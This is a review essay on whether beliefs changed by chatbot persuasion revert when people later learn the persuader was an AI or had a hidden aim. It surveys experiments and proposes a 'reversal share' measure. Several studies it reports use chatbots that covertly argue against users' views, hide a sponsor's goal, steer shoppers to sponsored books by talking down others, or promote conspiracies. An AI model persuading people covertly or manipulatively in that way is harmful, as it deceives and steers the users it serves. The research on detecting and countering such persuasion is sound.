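# What happens to changed beliefs when people learn that the persuader was an AI

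## The late reveal and its possible outcomes

Chatbots built on large language models can shift opinions within minutes. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had British adults exchange two to six turns with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Among people who saw no label, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. Nearly all of them realised they were talking to a machine. In other settings, people do not realise this, or do not know what the machine's operator wanted them to believe, or take invented facts for real ones. Some of them find out later. A late reveal is information about the persuader that arrives after the persuasion, and the question is what then happens to the new belief.

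Suppose Ines opposes a plan to charge drivers for entering her city and rates her support at 40 on a scale from 0 to 100. In an online discussion, a stranger spends an evening answering her objections with traffic figures from other cities and a story about his own commute, and her rating rises to 60. A week later, the forum's moderators announce that the stranger was a chatbot, much as users of a Reddit debate forum learned in 2025 that researchers had been running AI accounts among them. Ines may go back to 40, or she may stay at 60 and be furious.

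### Identity, intent and falsity

The moderators' announcement could contain up to three pieces of news, and each would give Ines a different reason to think again.

An identity disclosure tells people only that the persuader is an AI. For Ines, it discredits the chatbot's story about its commute, since a chatbot has no commute, but the traffic figures are as reliable as they were before. An intent disclosure tells people what the persuader was trying to get them to believe or do. If a maker of toll cameras set up the chatbot to win support for the charge, the figures may still be correct, but Ines has reason to suspect that somebody left out the cities where a charge failed. News of falsity tells people that the claims themselves were untrue. If the chatbot made the figures up, Ines has lost part of her reason for changing her view, and the case for going back towards 40 is much stronger.

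Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment suggests how much this distinction can matter, although participants saw the disclosures before the chat. With an identity label, the average shift was 13.1 points, practically the same as with no label. A card that also disclosed the chatbot's aim, its method and its instruction to hide that aim cut the shift to 6.3 points. Identity could still matter in a case like that of Ines, who believed the stranger was real. In every group in the experiment, 98 or 99 per cent of participants said they had been talking to a chatbot, so they learned almost nothing from the label.

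Reveals in actual studies often disclose the persuader's identity and purpose together. The debriefing message in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, told participants that one of their chat partners had been an AI "designed to build trust". A change of mind after that message could come from learning either fact. The reveal in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) focused more narrowly on AI involvement. Readers rated a text, learned what percentage of it an AI had written or edited, and answered the same five questions again. But each reader went through four texts in turn, so they could expect the disclosure from the second text on.

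### What can happen to the belief, and to the persuader's standing

The baseline is the belief as measured before the persuasive conversation. Reversion means that the changed belief moves partly or completely back to the baseline after the reveal. Persistence means that it stays where the conversation left it. Overshoot means that it moves back past the baseline, so that Ines ends up more hostile to the charge than she was before the conversation.

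Hardening can mean that the belief moves further in the persuader's direction after the reveal, or that it stays where it is but becomes harder to change. A single rating after the reveal can detect only the first. To detect the second, a researcher has to present a counter-argument afterwards and see whether people who learned that the persuader was a chatbot resist it more than people who did not.

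Backlash against the source is anger, distrust or a wish to punish, aimed at the persuader, its sponsor or AI in general. It can accompany any of the outcomes above, so studies need separate questions about belief and feeling towards the source. There is good evidence that the two can change separately. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some users of a custom-built assistant a version that covertly argued against their view of universal basic income. Attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations. Willingness to recommend the assistant and keep using it fell by 0.113 without any reveal; some users had evidently noticed something. Stated trust in the platform did not measurably change, so feeling towards the source also needs more than one question.

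If researchers ask people only about the source after the reveal, the answers may not show whether people kept the belief. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people take advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, then disclosed that aim after the chat. Ratings of the advice and trust in AI assistants generally both fell, but the researchers last measured the belief itself before the disclosure. Afterwards they asked whether the news had changed people's opinion of the agent "and/or" the information it gave, so someone who thought less of the agent but still believed the information could answer yes. The scam study has a related gap. One of its questions was whether knowing about the AI would have changed participants' responses, which concerns how they would have acted if warned, not what they believe now.

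### The reversal share

The size of a reversion means little without the size of the change that came before it. Five points back is a lot for someone who moved six and not much for someone who moved forty. The reversal share puts the two together:

reversal share = (belief after conversation − belief after reveal) ÷ (belief after conversation − baseline)

Ines moved from 40 to 60, so the denominator is 20. If she drops to 50 after the reveal, the numerator is 10 and the share is 0.5, which means the reveal has undone half of the change. Here are the other outcomes, again with invented numbers.

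| Outcome | Baseline | After conversation | After reveal | Reversal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 40 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Partial reversion | 40 | 60 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Full reversion | 40 | 60 | 40 | 1 |
| Overshoot | 40 | 60 | 34 | 1.3 |
| Hardening (further movement) | 40 | 60 | 66 | −0.3 |

The formula also works when the persuader argued a belief down. For someone who went from 80 to 65 and then back up to 71, the share of the change reversed is (65 − 71) ÷ (65 − 80), or 0.4. Backlash has no row in the table because it is not a position on the belief scale. Hardening that only makes a belief more difficult to shift would appear in the table as persistence.

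The reversal share is undefined for a person whose belief the conversation did not change, and it can take almost any value for a person who moved one point, so it is safer to calculate it from group averages than person by person. Even a group's share would be mostly noise if the initial shift were as small as the one Velez and colleagues found, whose standard error was half its size. An average can also hide large differences between people. A group share of 0.5 results whether everyone goes halfway back to the baseline or half the group returns fully and the other half keeps its new belief.

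### An experiment that would answer the question

In the basic design, researchers measure the belief before the conversation, right after it, and again after the reveal. Between the second and third measurements, they randomly assign participants to groups. They tell one group that the persuader was an AI, tell another that it was a human, and tell a third nothing. Separate groups could learn about the persuader's purpose or about false claims. Everyone also answers questions about the persuader and its sponsor, preferably after the belief question, so that anger does not affect the belief rating.

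Suppose all groups start at 40 and reach 60, and that the final averages are 56 for people told nothing, 54 for people told "human" and 50 for people told "AI". The "AI" group loses 10 of the 20 points it gained, a reversal share of 0.5. But 4 of those points (a share of 0.2) would have been lost anyway, because the group told nothing lost 4 as well. The "human" group lost 2 more than that, so another 2 points (0.1) are due to getting any message about one's partner and being reminded of the conversation. Only the remaining 4 points (0.2) are due to learning that the partner was an AI.

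The "human" message has a precedent in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), where people read policy arguments with an AI label, a human label or no label. Any label came before the argument. If the persuader was a chatbot, the "human" message is a lie that the researchers must correct at the end. They could avoid this by having real people persuade some of the participants, but the conversations would then differ in more than the label.

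Each comparison group is there because something other than the reveal can move the third measurement.

Regression to the mean can look like an effect of the reveal. Any rating contains some chance, so a person who happened to answer high on one occasion will tend to answer lower on the next. If a researcher selects the people whose belief rose most in the conversation and checks on them after a reveal, some will come down whatever the reveal contained. The same problem affects the first half of the experiment when people are admitted because of an extreme belief. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) used AI dialogues to argue people out of conspiracy theories. They admitted only participants at or above the midpoint of the belief scale, so they gave a control group a chat about something irrelevant, such as cats and dogs. Belief fell by 1.4 points in the control group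 and by 14.6 in the treated group, so chance and repetition explain perhaps a tenth of the raw fall. That share could differ for a reveal, where the changes may be smaller.

Changed beliefs also fade without a reveal. In a side experiment by Velez and colleagues, an assistant that praised social media shifted views by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later, a reversal share of 0.4. The two estimates are too imprecise to make the exact share reliable, but researchers who revealed the persuader after three weeks without keeping a comparison group uninformed could easily have attributed the whole reversal to the reveal.

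Being asked again may also lead people to reconsider or even out their answers. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), shoppers picked an e-book using a search page or a chatbot, then chose between keeping it and taking a dollar. They made that choice again after a debriefing that identified the sponsored books. Where a chatbot had pushed sponsored books, the share of shoppers keeping theirs fell by about 5 percentage points, which the researchers interpret as a reaction against manipulation. But the share fell by the same amount among shoppers who had been warned at the start and had seen "Sponsored" labels throughout. If shoppers were reacting to what the debriefing told them, this group should have had less to react to.

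Those shoppers may not have absorbed the warning, since on average they scored only 35 per cent at identifying the promoted books. Or the debriefing itself may have made them reconsider. Repetition alone seems a weak explanation, because the figure fell by only 1.2 points in the search-page group, which could be chance. But everyone was debriefed, so the data cannot show which explanation is right. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) also lacks an undebriefed comparison group. It reports a 13.6-point rise in conspiracy belief, then a 19.2-point fall after a corrective debriefing, a reversal share of about 1.4.

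Participants may also guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly, a problem the psychologist Martin Orne called demand characteristics in 1962. The evidence from ordinary online experiments is fairly reassuring. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a test by Mummolo and Peterson with over 12,000 participants, in which telling people the hypothesis did not change the results. A reveal seems a harder case, because when researchers announce that their own chatbot misled participants, it is fairly obvious which answer to the next question will look respectable. The "human" message helps somewhat, because it also comes from the researchers and draws attention to the partner, but hints less at the right response. It does not help with a reveal of falsity, because telling participants that a claim was false is nearly the same as telling them which answer is expected.

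Studies of a late reveal have to randomly assign some people to hear it and others not to, because people can't unlearn it. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 volunteers each had four conversations with a persuasive chatbot. After the second, the experimenter told them that the chatbot could read their heart rate and pupil size. They rated it less persuasive from then on, but their attitudes moved towards its positions about as much as before. Because everyone heard the announcement at the halfway point, the lower ratings may just as well reflect tiredness or familiarity, as the researchers acknowledge.

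### Why a label beforehand is a different treatment

In much of the research on AI persuasion and disclosure, people are told about the AI before it tries to persuade them. Those results may not apply to Ines, because a label shown beforehand can affect things that a late reveal cannot.

Telling people beforehand that they will be talking to an AI can change whether the conversation takes place, and how. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomised more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to sales calls from chatbots or human workers. Disclosing the bot before the conversation cut purchases by more than 79.7 per cent. Customers were curt and the calls much shorter, so they heard less of the pitch. According to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), the publisher's announcement of the study, other customers learned about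 the bot only after the conversation or after buying something, and this late disclosure reduced the loss. The calls were scripted and used the technology of 2019, and buying something is different from changing a belief. Still, part of the loss clearly arose during the conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr kept their participants talking for at least two rounds, and they note that in a real campaign people who saw the intent card might leave.

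A label can also affect how people take in what follows it. The brain recordings in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) suggest that viewers begin to process a picture differently as soon as they see the label, before they have fully judged the picture. Faces are very different from arguments about road charges, but a reader who is warned first also sees the label before the content, and so can doubt each claim as it arrives and argue back. Ines, however, took in the traffic figures in good faith a week ago, and now has to work out from memory which of her reasons came from the chatbot.

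A warning can also come in the middle of a conversation. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, half the participants began to see notices about the chatbot's manipulative tactics after its third reply, when they still had at least four messages to send. These participants' beliefs moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's hidden aim, compared with 15.3 points for people who saw no notices. The 12-point difference combines any change the notices reversed with any further change they prevented, whereas a late reveal can only reverse change that has already happened.

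## What knowing in advance that the persuader is an AI changes

Telling people beforehand that the persuader is an AI is a different treatment from telling them afterward, but its effect helps in estimating how much a later disclosure could undo. If people who know from the start give the AI's arguments much less weight, people who find out later could still discount those arguments. If people who know from the start change their minds as much as everyone else, there is less reason to expect that finding out later would return a belief to its baseline.

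### Experiments in which the AI label made no difference

In the summer of 2024, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans a short argument for one of four policies, such as paying college athletes or importing medicines. They chose policies on which few people have firm opinions, so that the arguments could persuade people and a label could reduce that effect. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the arguments, but one group saw a label crediting an expert AI model, another saw a label crediting a policy expert, and a third saw no label. They published the experiment as *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*.

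Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. It rose 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human label. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more, so this gap could easily be chance. The rise was practically the same with the AI label as with no label.

For someone like Ines, who thought her partner was a person, the relevant comparison is with the human label, and it does not rule out a small effect. Excluding the few participants who had not believed their label widened the gap to 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance. Older participants also responded less well to the AI label than to the human one. Still, even the largest gap in the main interval is less than a third of the average shift.

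In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI changes people's beliefs less in conversation when they are told it is an AI. Their 955 participants each described a conspiracy theory they believed, or another belief that most experts reject, and then discussed it with GPT-4o for two rounds. The researchers introduced GPT-4o to some participants as an AI and to others as an "expert", and designed the chat so that the partner could plausibly be human. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and belief in the other claims by about 5, with no significant difference between the two introductions.

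Not everyone who was told their partner was an "expert" believed they had a human partner. In comments at the end, 45 per cent of this group clearly wrote about a person, 21 per cent suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI did not change the result, but this check is weaker than the original comparison because people who see through a deception may differ from the rest.

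Rauchfleisch and Jungherr went further and set out to show that the label's effect is negligible, which requires stronger evidence than failing to detect an effect. Before collecting data, they decided that any difference below 3.7 points would count as negligible. They took the 60 policies from an earlier experiment in which people had been relatively easy to persuade about them. After adjustment for initial attitudes, the label changed the shift in attitudes by 0.06 points, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from about −2 to 2. It also made no meaningful difference to how warmly people felt about the chatbot or how manipulative they found it. Afterwards, 97.8 per cent of participants remembered the label, so the result can't be explained by people overlooking it.

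### Why the purpose matters more

The card that roughly halved the shift in the British experiment showed participants an AI label, a highlighted warning that the chatbot's goal was to change their opinion, and the position it would argue for. They had to spend at least ten seconds on the page. Further down, they could read the chatbot's instructions word for word and a note that it would use facts, evidence and expert opinions. During the chat, a banner above and below the messages repeated that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion". The estimated effect of these disclosures on the shift was negative for all 60 policies.

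Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain the result with the persuasion knowledge model, which the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994. According to the model, people learn over their lives what persuaders want and how they try to get it. When they notice a persuasion attempt, they combine this knowledge with what they know about the topic and the persuader to decide how to respond. Noticing the attempt can also change what the persuader's behaviour means to them. For example, a customer may stop enjoying a shop assistant's compliment after recognising it as a sales tactic.

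Learning that the persuader is an AI does not necessarily trigger any of this, because people can know they are talking to a chatbot and still treat it like an encyclopedia. If Ines had known from the first message that the stranger was a chatbot, she might have assumed its traffic figures came from a neutral search. She might have asked which cities were missing if she had known about the toll-camera maker.

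The answers people gave after the chat fit this account. The intent card raised their ratings of how aware they were of the persuasion attempt by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale, compared with the AI label alone, which did not raise them. People who saw the card found the conversation more manipulative and reported arguing back more in their heads. During the chat, 15.5 per cent of them used phrases such as "I disagree" or "not convinced", about twice the share in the other groups. But the researchers asked about mental counter-arguments only after the final attitude question, so people who had not changed their minds might have concluded that they must have been arguing.

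Participants who saw no label already scored about 4.6 out of 7 for awareness of the persuasion attempt, and the intent card raised this only to about 5.2. The researchers had presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, so many people already suspected what the chatbot was trying to do. Some of the card's effect may have come from learning that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its goal, or from having the warning on the screen throughout. The card and banner disclosed purpose, method and concealment together, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the three.

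Friestad and Wright also did not assume that people who notice a persuasion attempt will resist it. People want to stay in control of the outcome, and they may decide that the persuader has a point. In the British experiment, people who had read the chatbot's instructions still moved towards its position.

### A chatbot that announced its goal and still persuaded

Costello and colleagues also disclosed a chatbot's goal to some participants in *Just the Facts*, their study of conspiracy theories, but this made little difference to how much belief fell. In the standard version, participants read that they would talk to an advanced AI and that the purpose was to see how humans and AI can discuss complicated topics. A group of 132 people also read that the AI would try to persuade them that their conspiracy belief was false. Their belief fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 points in the standard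 version. Another 131 people read that they would debate the AI, with each side trying to persuade the other, and their belief fell by 11.9 points.

The conflict with the British result is smaller than it looks. The estimated loss from disclosing the goal was 1.8 points, with a 95 per cent interval from a loss of 6.1 points to a gain of 2.5. A loss of about 5.5 points, which would have halved the effect as the British card did, is just inside that interval. The researchers consider a loss that large unlikely, and put the probability that at least half of the effect survived at 97 per cent or more. But a loss of a quarter would fit their data well, and their groups were too small to detect it reliably.

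If the difference is real, the wording is an obvious possible explanation. The American participants read only one sentence about the AI's goal, and the same introduction asked them to remember that "the AI is neutral and non-judgmental", which works against that sentence. They saw no instructions or banner, and nothing suggested that the AI would hide its aim.

The two groups also had different ideas of who was behind the chatbot. The British participants heard from a campaign that wanted support for its policy and so had a reason to leave out inconvenient evidence. The American participants had no sponsor to suspect except the researchers. This difference could matter a great deal under the persuasion knowledge model, which holds that people judge an argument partly by what they know about the persuader's motives. British participants who saw the intent card judged the campaign's methods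 more harshly and supported stronger penalties for it. But every group in the British experiment heard from the same campaign, so the experiment does not show what would have happened without one.

The topic may matter too. When Costello and colleagues told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief in conspiracies fell by only 3.8 points, so much of its usual effect seems to depend on the content of its arguments. People can judge evidence about the moon landings on its merits even if they know that the AI is meant to convince them. The British chatbot also relied on facts, so the use of evidence cannot be the whole explanation. But deciding whether to support a policy usually means weighing benefits against drawbacks, and someone who suspects that the chatbot has left out the drawbacks has a good reason to withhold support even if every fact it mentions is true.

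I would want to see the same card used for both topics, with and without a named sponsor, before choosing between these explanations. The safest reading for now is that disclosing a persuasive goal can reduce persuasion considerably, but a brief mention of it may do little when the persuader seems disinterested and has good evidence.

### When the word "AI" does matter

Some evidence suggests that the persuader's identity does matter. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, expected people to be more open to correction from an AI but found they were less open. British and American adults with negative attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines discussed a conspiracy theory about the disease with Claude, Anthropic's model. Some participants knew they were talking to an AI. Others thought their partner was a communication student, a journalist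 or a trainee social worker, and the researchers added delays and ran the study only during office hours to keep up the pretence. The AI wrote in the same human-like style in both groups.

Belief fell by 7.1 points among people who knew their partner was an AI and by about 13 points among people who believed their partner was human. But the researchers had removed 87 people from the human-label group for doubting that their partner was human, leaving about 180, and such sceptics may be harder to persuade in general. If the 87 had not changed their minds at all, the full group's average fall would have been a little under 9 points, close to the result for the AI label. If they had responded like the people who knew their partner was an AI, it would have been about 11. So the exclusions probably exaggerate the gap, though they may not account for all of it.

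Ballot and colleagues suggest two reasons why their result differs from that of Boissin and colleagues. Health is more personal than most conspiracy theories, so people may pay closer attention to who is advising them, and attitudes to chatbots may have worsened between the two studies. Participants rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed human, and those who saw their partner as more neutral changed their minds more. But they gave these ratings after the conversation, so changing their minds may also have led them to rate their partner more favorably.

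Knowing that the persuader is an AI can also make people easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed everyday questions, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a chatbot that always took the other side. Compared with participants who thought they were talking to another participant, those who knew it was an AI disagreed less, used fewer words like "but" and "however", gave fewer reasons for their own position, and changed their minds more.

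Tomaino attributes this to a belief that AI cannot be persuaded. People enjoy changing another person's mind, so arguing with a person seems worth the effort. Many participants thought an AI had no real opinions or only fixed ones, so they didn't bother to argue with it. But arguing makes people come up with reasons for their original view, which strengthens it, and those who don't argue lack that protection. Participants argued more when they were told that the AI could be persuaded or were given the goal of persuading it, and the AI then lost some of its advantage. The advantage also disappeared when people received a one-way message they could not answer, which is consistent with what Gallegos and colleagues found for written arguments.

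Boissin and colleagues did not see the same pattern in their transcripts. People who knew they were talking to an AI used a smaller vocabulary than people who thought they were talking to an expert, but roughly as many words that connect arguments. Perhaps people defend a conspiracy theory equally hard against anyone, but think the best time to exercise is worth arguing about only with a responsive partner. Or people may think an expert is about as unlikely to give way as an AI, in which case the comparison would not have revealed the difference that Tomaino describes.

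People's assumptions about an AI partner may therefore matter more than the label "AI" itself. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment that directly changed one such assumption. In it, 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, for instance that every job an immigrant takes is one job fewer for a citizen. All of them knew they were talking to ChatGPT. Before the conversation, some read that the model's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. A stronger version of this warning added true information about political donations and statements by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photo of him with a politician from that party.

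Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The milder warning reduced this fall by 23 per cent and the stronger one by 28 per cent. Among people who had firmly held the misconception, the stronger warning cut the share who gave it up completely from 34.4 to 22.1 per cent. Both warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than a general caution that AI systems can be biased. People who read the stronger warning also wrote more and argued more, so the reluctance to argue with an AI apparently does not extend to one that seems to be on the other side.

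Some of the clearest effects of AI labels are on how people rate a text, which differs from whether it changes their minds. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a study by Karinshak and colleagues in which people rated AI-written pro-vaccination messages above those of the CDC, the American public health agency, when they did not know the sources, but preferred the CDC's when they did. According to the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, Ji and Zhang found that an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments partly offset this.

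A Chinese experiment suggests that learning a text came from an AI may not move people towards the truth. In it, 433 people rated the credibility of eight posts about food and health, half of them accurate and half false. Some carried a red notice that an AI had generated the text. The notice lowered the credibility of the accurate posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale and raised that of the false ones. The researchers suggest that readers may see AI as objective, which helps a false claim that sounds factual, but also as lacking the human expertise they look for in a good explanation. Participants rated single posts and did not report their beliefs before and after, so the reversal share cannot be calculated from this experiment.

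### What the EU's AI Act requires, and when

European law focuses on telling people that they are dealing with an AI. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has required providers of chatbots and other AI systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people learn this, unless it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person in the circumstances. Under Article 50(5), people must receive the information clearly and no later than their first interaction with the system, so telling them at the end of the conversation would be too late.

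Article 50 does not require a chatbot to disclose what it is trying to make people believe. The stranger in the forum could have satisfied Article 50(1) by saying in its first message that it was an AI, without mentioning the toll-camera company. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point to the EU's rules on political advertising as a better model. Those rules require advertisements to name their sponsor and, if they use personal data to target people, to explain how. They do not cover AI chatbots, but the British results suggest that a similar duty could have more effect than a label identifying the chatbot as an AI, provided somebody checks that the disclosed purpose is the real one.

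If providers follow Article 50(1), fewer people in the EU should find out only later that a chatbot was not human. People could still find out its purpose only later.

### From early labels to late reveals

Suppose a late reveal removed as much persuasion as the same information would have prevented beforehand. The reversal share would then equal the proportion by which persuasion was lower in the better-informed group. Under this assumption, the experiments above give the following rough figures.

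| Experiment | What the better-informed group knew | Comparison group | Implied reversal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | The author was an AI | Thought the author was a policy expert | 0.11 |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The partner was an AI | Saw no label | 0 |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The partner was an AI with a hidden persuasive goal | Saw no label | 0.50 |
| Costello and colleagues | The AI would try to change their belief | Read the standard introduction | 0.17 |
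| Ballot and colleagues | The partner was an AI | Thought the partner was human | 0.45 |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | The AI might be biased against their party | Read no warning | 0.28 |

None of these figures comes close to full reversion. Most of the evidence suggests that learning only that the persuader was an AI reverses almost none of the persuasion, though the COVID-19 study is an exception. Learning about the persuader's purpose or bias reverses more, but at least half of the persuasion remains.

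The assumption behind the table could be wrong in either direction. A late reveal might undo less of the belief change because it can't prompt people to argue back during the conversation, as the British intent card and the stronger warning about ChatGPT's bias did.

A late reveal might instead reduce persuasion more than an advance label does. If Tomaino is right, telling people in advance that their conversation partner is an AI can make them trust it less but also argue with it less. These effects could cancel out, so the label would appear to make no difference to persuasion. People who find out afterwards have already done their arguing, so only the loss of trust would remain. The experiment by Gallegos and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that this loss is large, at least for short policy texts. Participants could not argue with the author, so reduced arguing could not have masked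 a loss of trust, yet the label still had no clear effect.

A more serious problem is that 98 or 99 per cent of people in the British experiment recognised the chatbot anyway, so the label gave them no new information. Of those who saw no label, 29.5 per cent even remembered seeing one. The zero in the table therefore shows the effect of telling people something they already know. The written arguments are better evidence. Without a label, 39 per cent of readers thought that a human had written the text, 31 per cent thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure, so the AI label must have been informative for many of the people who saw it. But nobody had pretended to be human to persuade them.

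Boissin and colleagues and Ballot and colleagues deceived people about their partner, but they took the final belief rating before telling them the truth. Their experiments compare people who held different beliefs about the persuader. Ines's own belief about the persuader changes, and she also learns that somebody lied to her. The lie about the commute gives her a reason to doubt the traffic figures too, which she would not have had if the stranger had introduced itself as a chatbot.

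## When people are told afterwards who persuaded them, or why

Few researchers have revealed a persuader's purpose after the persuasion and then asked people the original question again. Salvi and colleagues did so in their shopping experiments, where the second answer determined what participants received. Most others who revealed a hidden aim then asked only about the persuader or its advice. Nobody in these studies rebutted the persuader's claims, so any change of mind had to come from learning about the source or from the debriefing itself.

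### Keeping the book after learning about the sponsor

The 2,012 participants were American e-book readers who browsed a catalogue of about 5,500 titles and picked one to receive. A random fifth of the books they saw were "sponsored". One group used a search page that listed sponsored books first. Everyone else knew they were talking to a chatbot, so the debriefing could reveal its purpose but not that it was an AI.

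For one chatbot group, the sponsored books came first but had their ordinary descriptions. For the other three, the chatbot had instructions to persuade shoppers to choose the sponsored books. One of these three groups saw a warning and "Sponsored" labels. The other two saw no labels, and for one of them the chatbot also had instructions to be subtle.

The chatbots persuaded more shoppers to choose a sponsored book. On the search page, 22.4 per cent chose one, about what chance would produce, compared with 61.2 per cent with the unlabelled persuasive chatbot and 40.7 per cent with the subtle one. Before the debriefing, only 22.3 per cent of shoppers in the unlabelled group and 14.6 per cent in the subtle group said they had seen any bias, so most of them first learned of it from the debriefing.

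Shoppers chose between their book and a dollar, learned which books were sponsored, and chose again. The last column below is calculated from the published counts.

| Group | Kept the book at first | Change after debriefing | Switched from book to cash | Switched from cash to book | Share of keepers who gave up the book |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 33.1% | −1.2 points | 10 | 5 | 8% |
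| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first | 30.3% | −3.2 points | 14 | 1 | 11% |
| Persuasive chatbot, no labels | 37.6% | −5.2 points | 26 | 5 | 17% |
| Persuasive chatbot, warning and labels | 38.8% | −5.0 points | 23 | 3 | 15% |
| Persuasive chatbot, subtle | 38.2% | −5.2 points | 24 | 3 | 16% |

Salvi and colleagues had planned to analyse these choices with McNemar's test, which uses only the people who switched. If the debriefing made no difference, switches from book to cash should be about as common as switches from cash to book. The imbalance in the search page group could easily be chance (p = 0.30), but in every chatbot group it was very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001). Their main analysis, a regression that accounts for each person having answered twice, led to the same conclusions. They had predicted that nobody's choice would change, but choices in the chatbot groups did.

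Still, roughly five out of six people who had kept their book after talking to a persuasive chatbot kept it again. The figures include shoppers who had picked an unsponsored book and had less reason to reconsider, so those the chatbot had steered may have reacted more strongly. If all 26 people who gave up their book in the unlabelled group had picked a sponsored one, and shoppers had at first kept sponsored and unsponsored books equally often, then about 28 per cent of those who had kept a sponsored book gave it up, and most still kept theirs.

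The size of the bonus makes this more impressive. In a pilot, almost everyone took the cash when the researchers offered two dollars. So most people who preferred their book to one dollar probably valued it at less than two, and a modest loss of appeal should have been enough to make them switch to the cash. But they had made the first choice only minutes before, and some may have repeated it out of consistency or because they saw no reason to bother changing it.

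It is harder to say what the debriefing reversed. The chatbot had changed which book people picked, but the second choice only let them keep that book or take a dollar. A shopper could decide that she would rather have had another novel and still prefer the one she had to a dollar. To measure reversion, the researchers would have had to let people choose from the catalogue again. The chatbot also had not measurably made people more willing to keep their book, since the differences between groups before the debriefing, shown in the table's first column, were small enough to be chance. There is therefore no earlier rise to compare with the five-point fall, and no reversal share can be calculated.

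Even then, knowing which book was sponsored might not have been enough to undo the steering. The chatbots often talked down the unsponsored books, by adding caveats or by describing them in a flat sentence. These two habits predicted the choice of a sponsored book better than any form of praise did. Someone who learns that her novel was sponsored can discount the praise for it, but she may not realise that the chatbot made four other novels sound dull.

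There is also some doubt about whether people were reacting to the persuasion at all. The share keeping their book fell by 3.2 points even in the group whose chatbot had only listed sponsored books first, without promoting them. The fall was two points larger in the persuasion groups, but that difference could be chance. The gap of about four points between the persuasion groups and the search page is less likely to be chance. Perhaps people mind a commercial purpose more in a chatbot than in a search page, whatever the chatbot told them, which would fit the equally large fall among shoppers who had seen the labels all along. But the two groups that differed only in having a search page or a chatbot were also just two points apart, so this explanation is only plausible.

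### What people think of advice once they know its aim

In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, 250 people took advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim and saw no notices about its tactics. They chose a question, such as whether companies can be trusted with their data, and exchanged seven to ten messages with the chatbot about it. Before and after the chat, they rated a related statement from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), with 50 meaning uncertain. The average rating rose by 15.3 points, from about 37 to about 53. On average, the chatbot substantially changed people's beliefs, moving them from leaning towards disbelief to being roughly undecided.

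Some of that rise may be regression to the mean, because the researchers offered people topics that they had first rated low and with little confidence. This effect is probably small, because the researchers chose topics the same way for the 238 people who saw notices during the chat, and that group's average rose by only 3.3 points.

After the second belief rating, Smith and colleagues told everyone that the chatbot had instructions to use manipulative tactics, and told them what it had been steering them towards. They called this a partial debriefing because a fuller explanation came later. Participants then rated the advice again on the same five statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They did not rate the belief again, so it is unknown how much of the 15.3-point change remained after the debriefing.

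| Statement about the advice | No notices: before debriefing | No notices: after | Notices during the chat: before debriefing | Notices during the chat: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It was accurate | 4.91 | 3.93 | 3.76 | 3.15 |
| It was well-rounded | 4.54 | 3.66 | 3.20 | 2.73 |
| It was biased | 4.30 | 5.28 | 5.55 | 5.85 |
| It could help with my situation | 4.74 | 4.09 | 3.70 | 3.29 |
| I plan to act on some of it | 4.24 | 3.63 | 3.23 | 2.81 |

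All these changes were larger than chance would explain. Among people who had seen no notices, ratings of accuracy fell by nearly a point. Their intention to act on the advice, which is the closest the study has to a repeated measure of persuasion, fell by 0.61 points, from slightly above the midpoint of the scale to slightly below it. Many people must therefore still have intended to follow some advice from a chatbot that they now knew had tried to manipulate them. That could be reasonable, since the statement they rated referred to "at least some" of the advice, and a chatbot promoting a paid service can also suggest joining a club.

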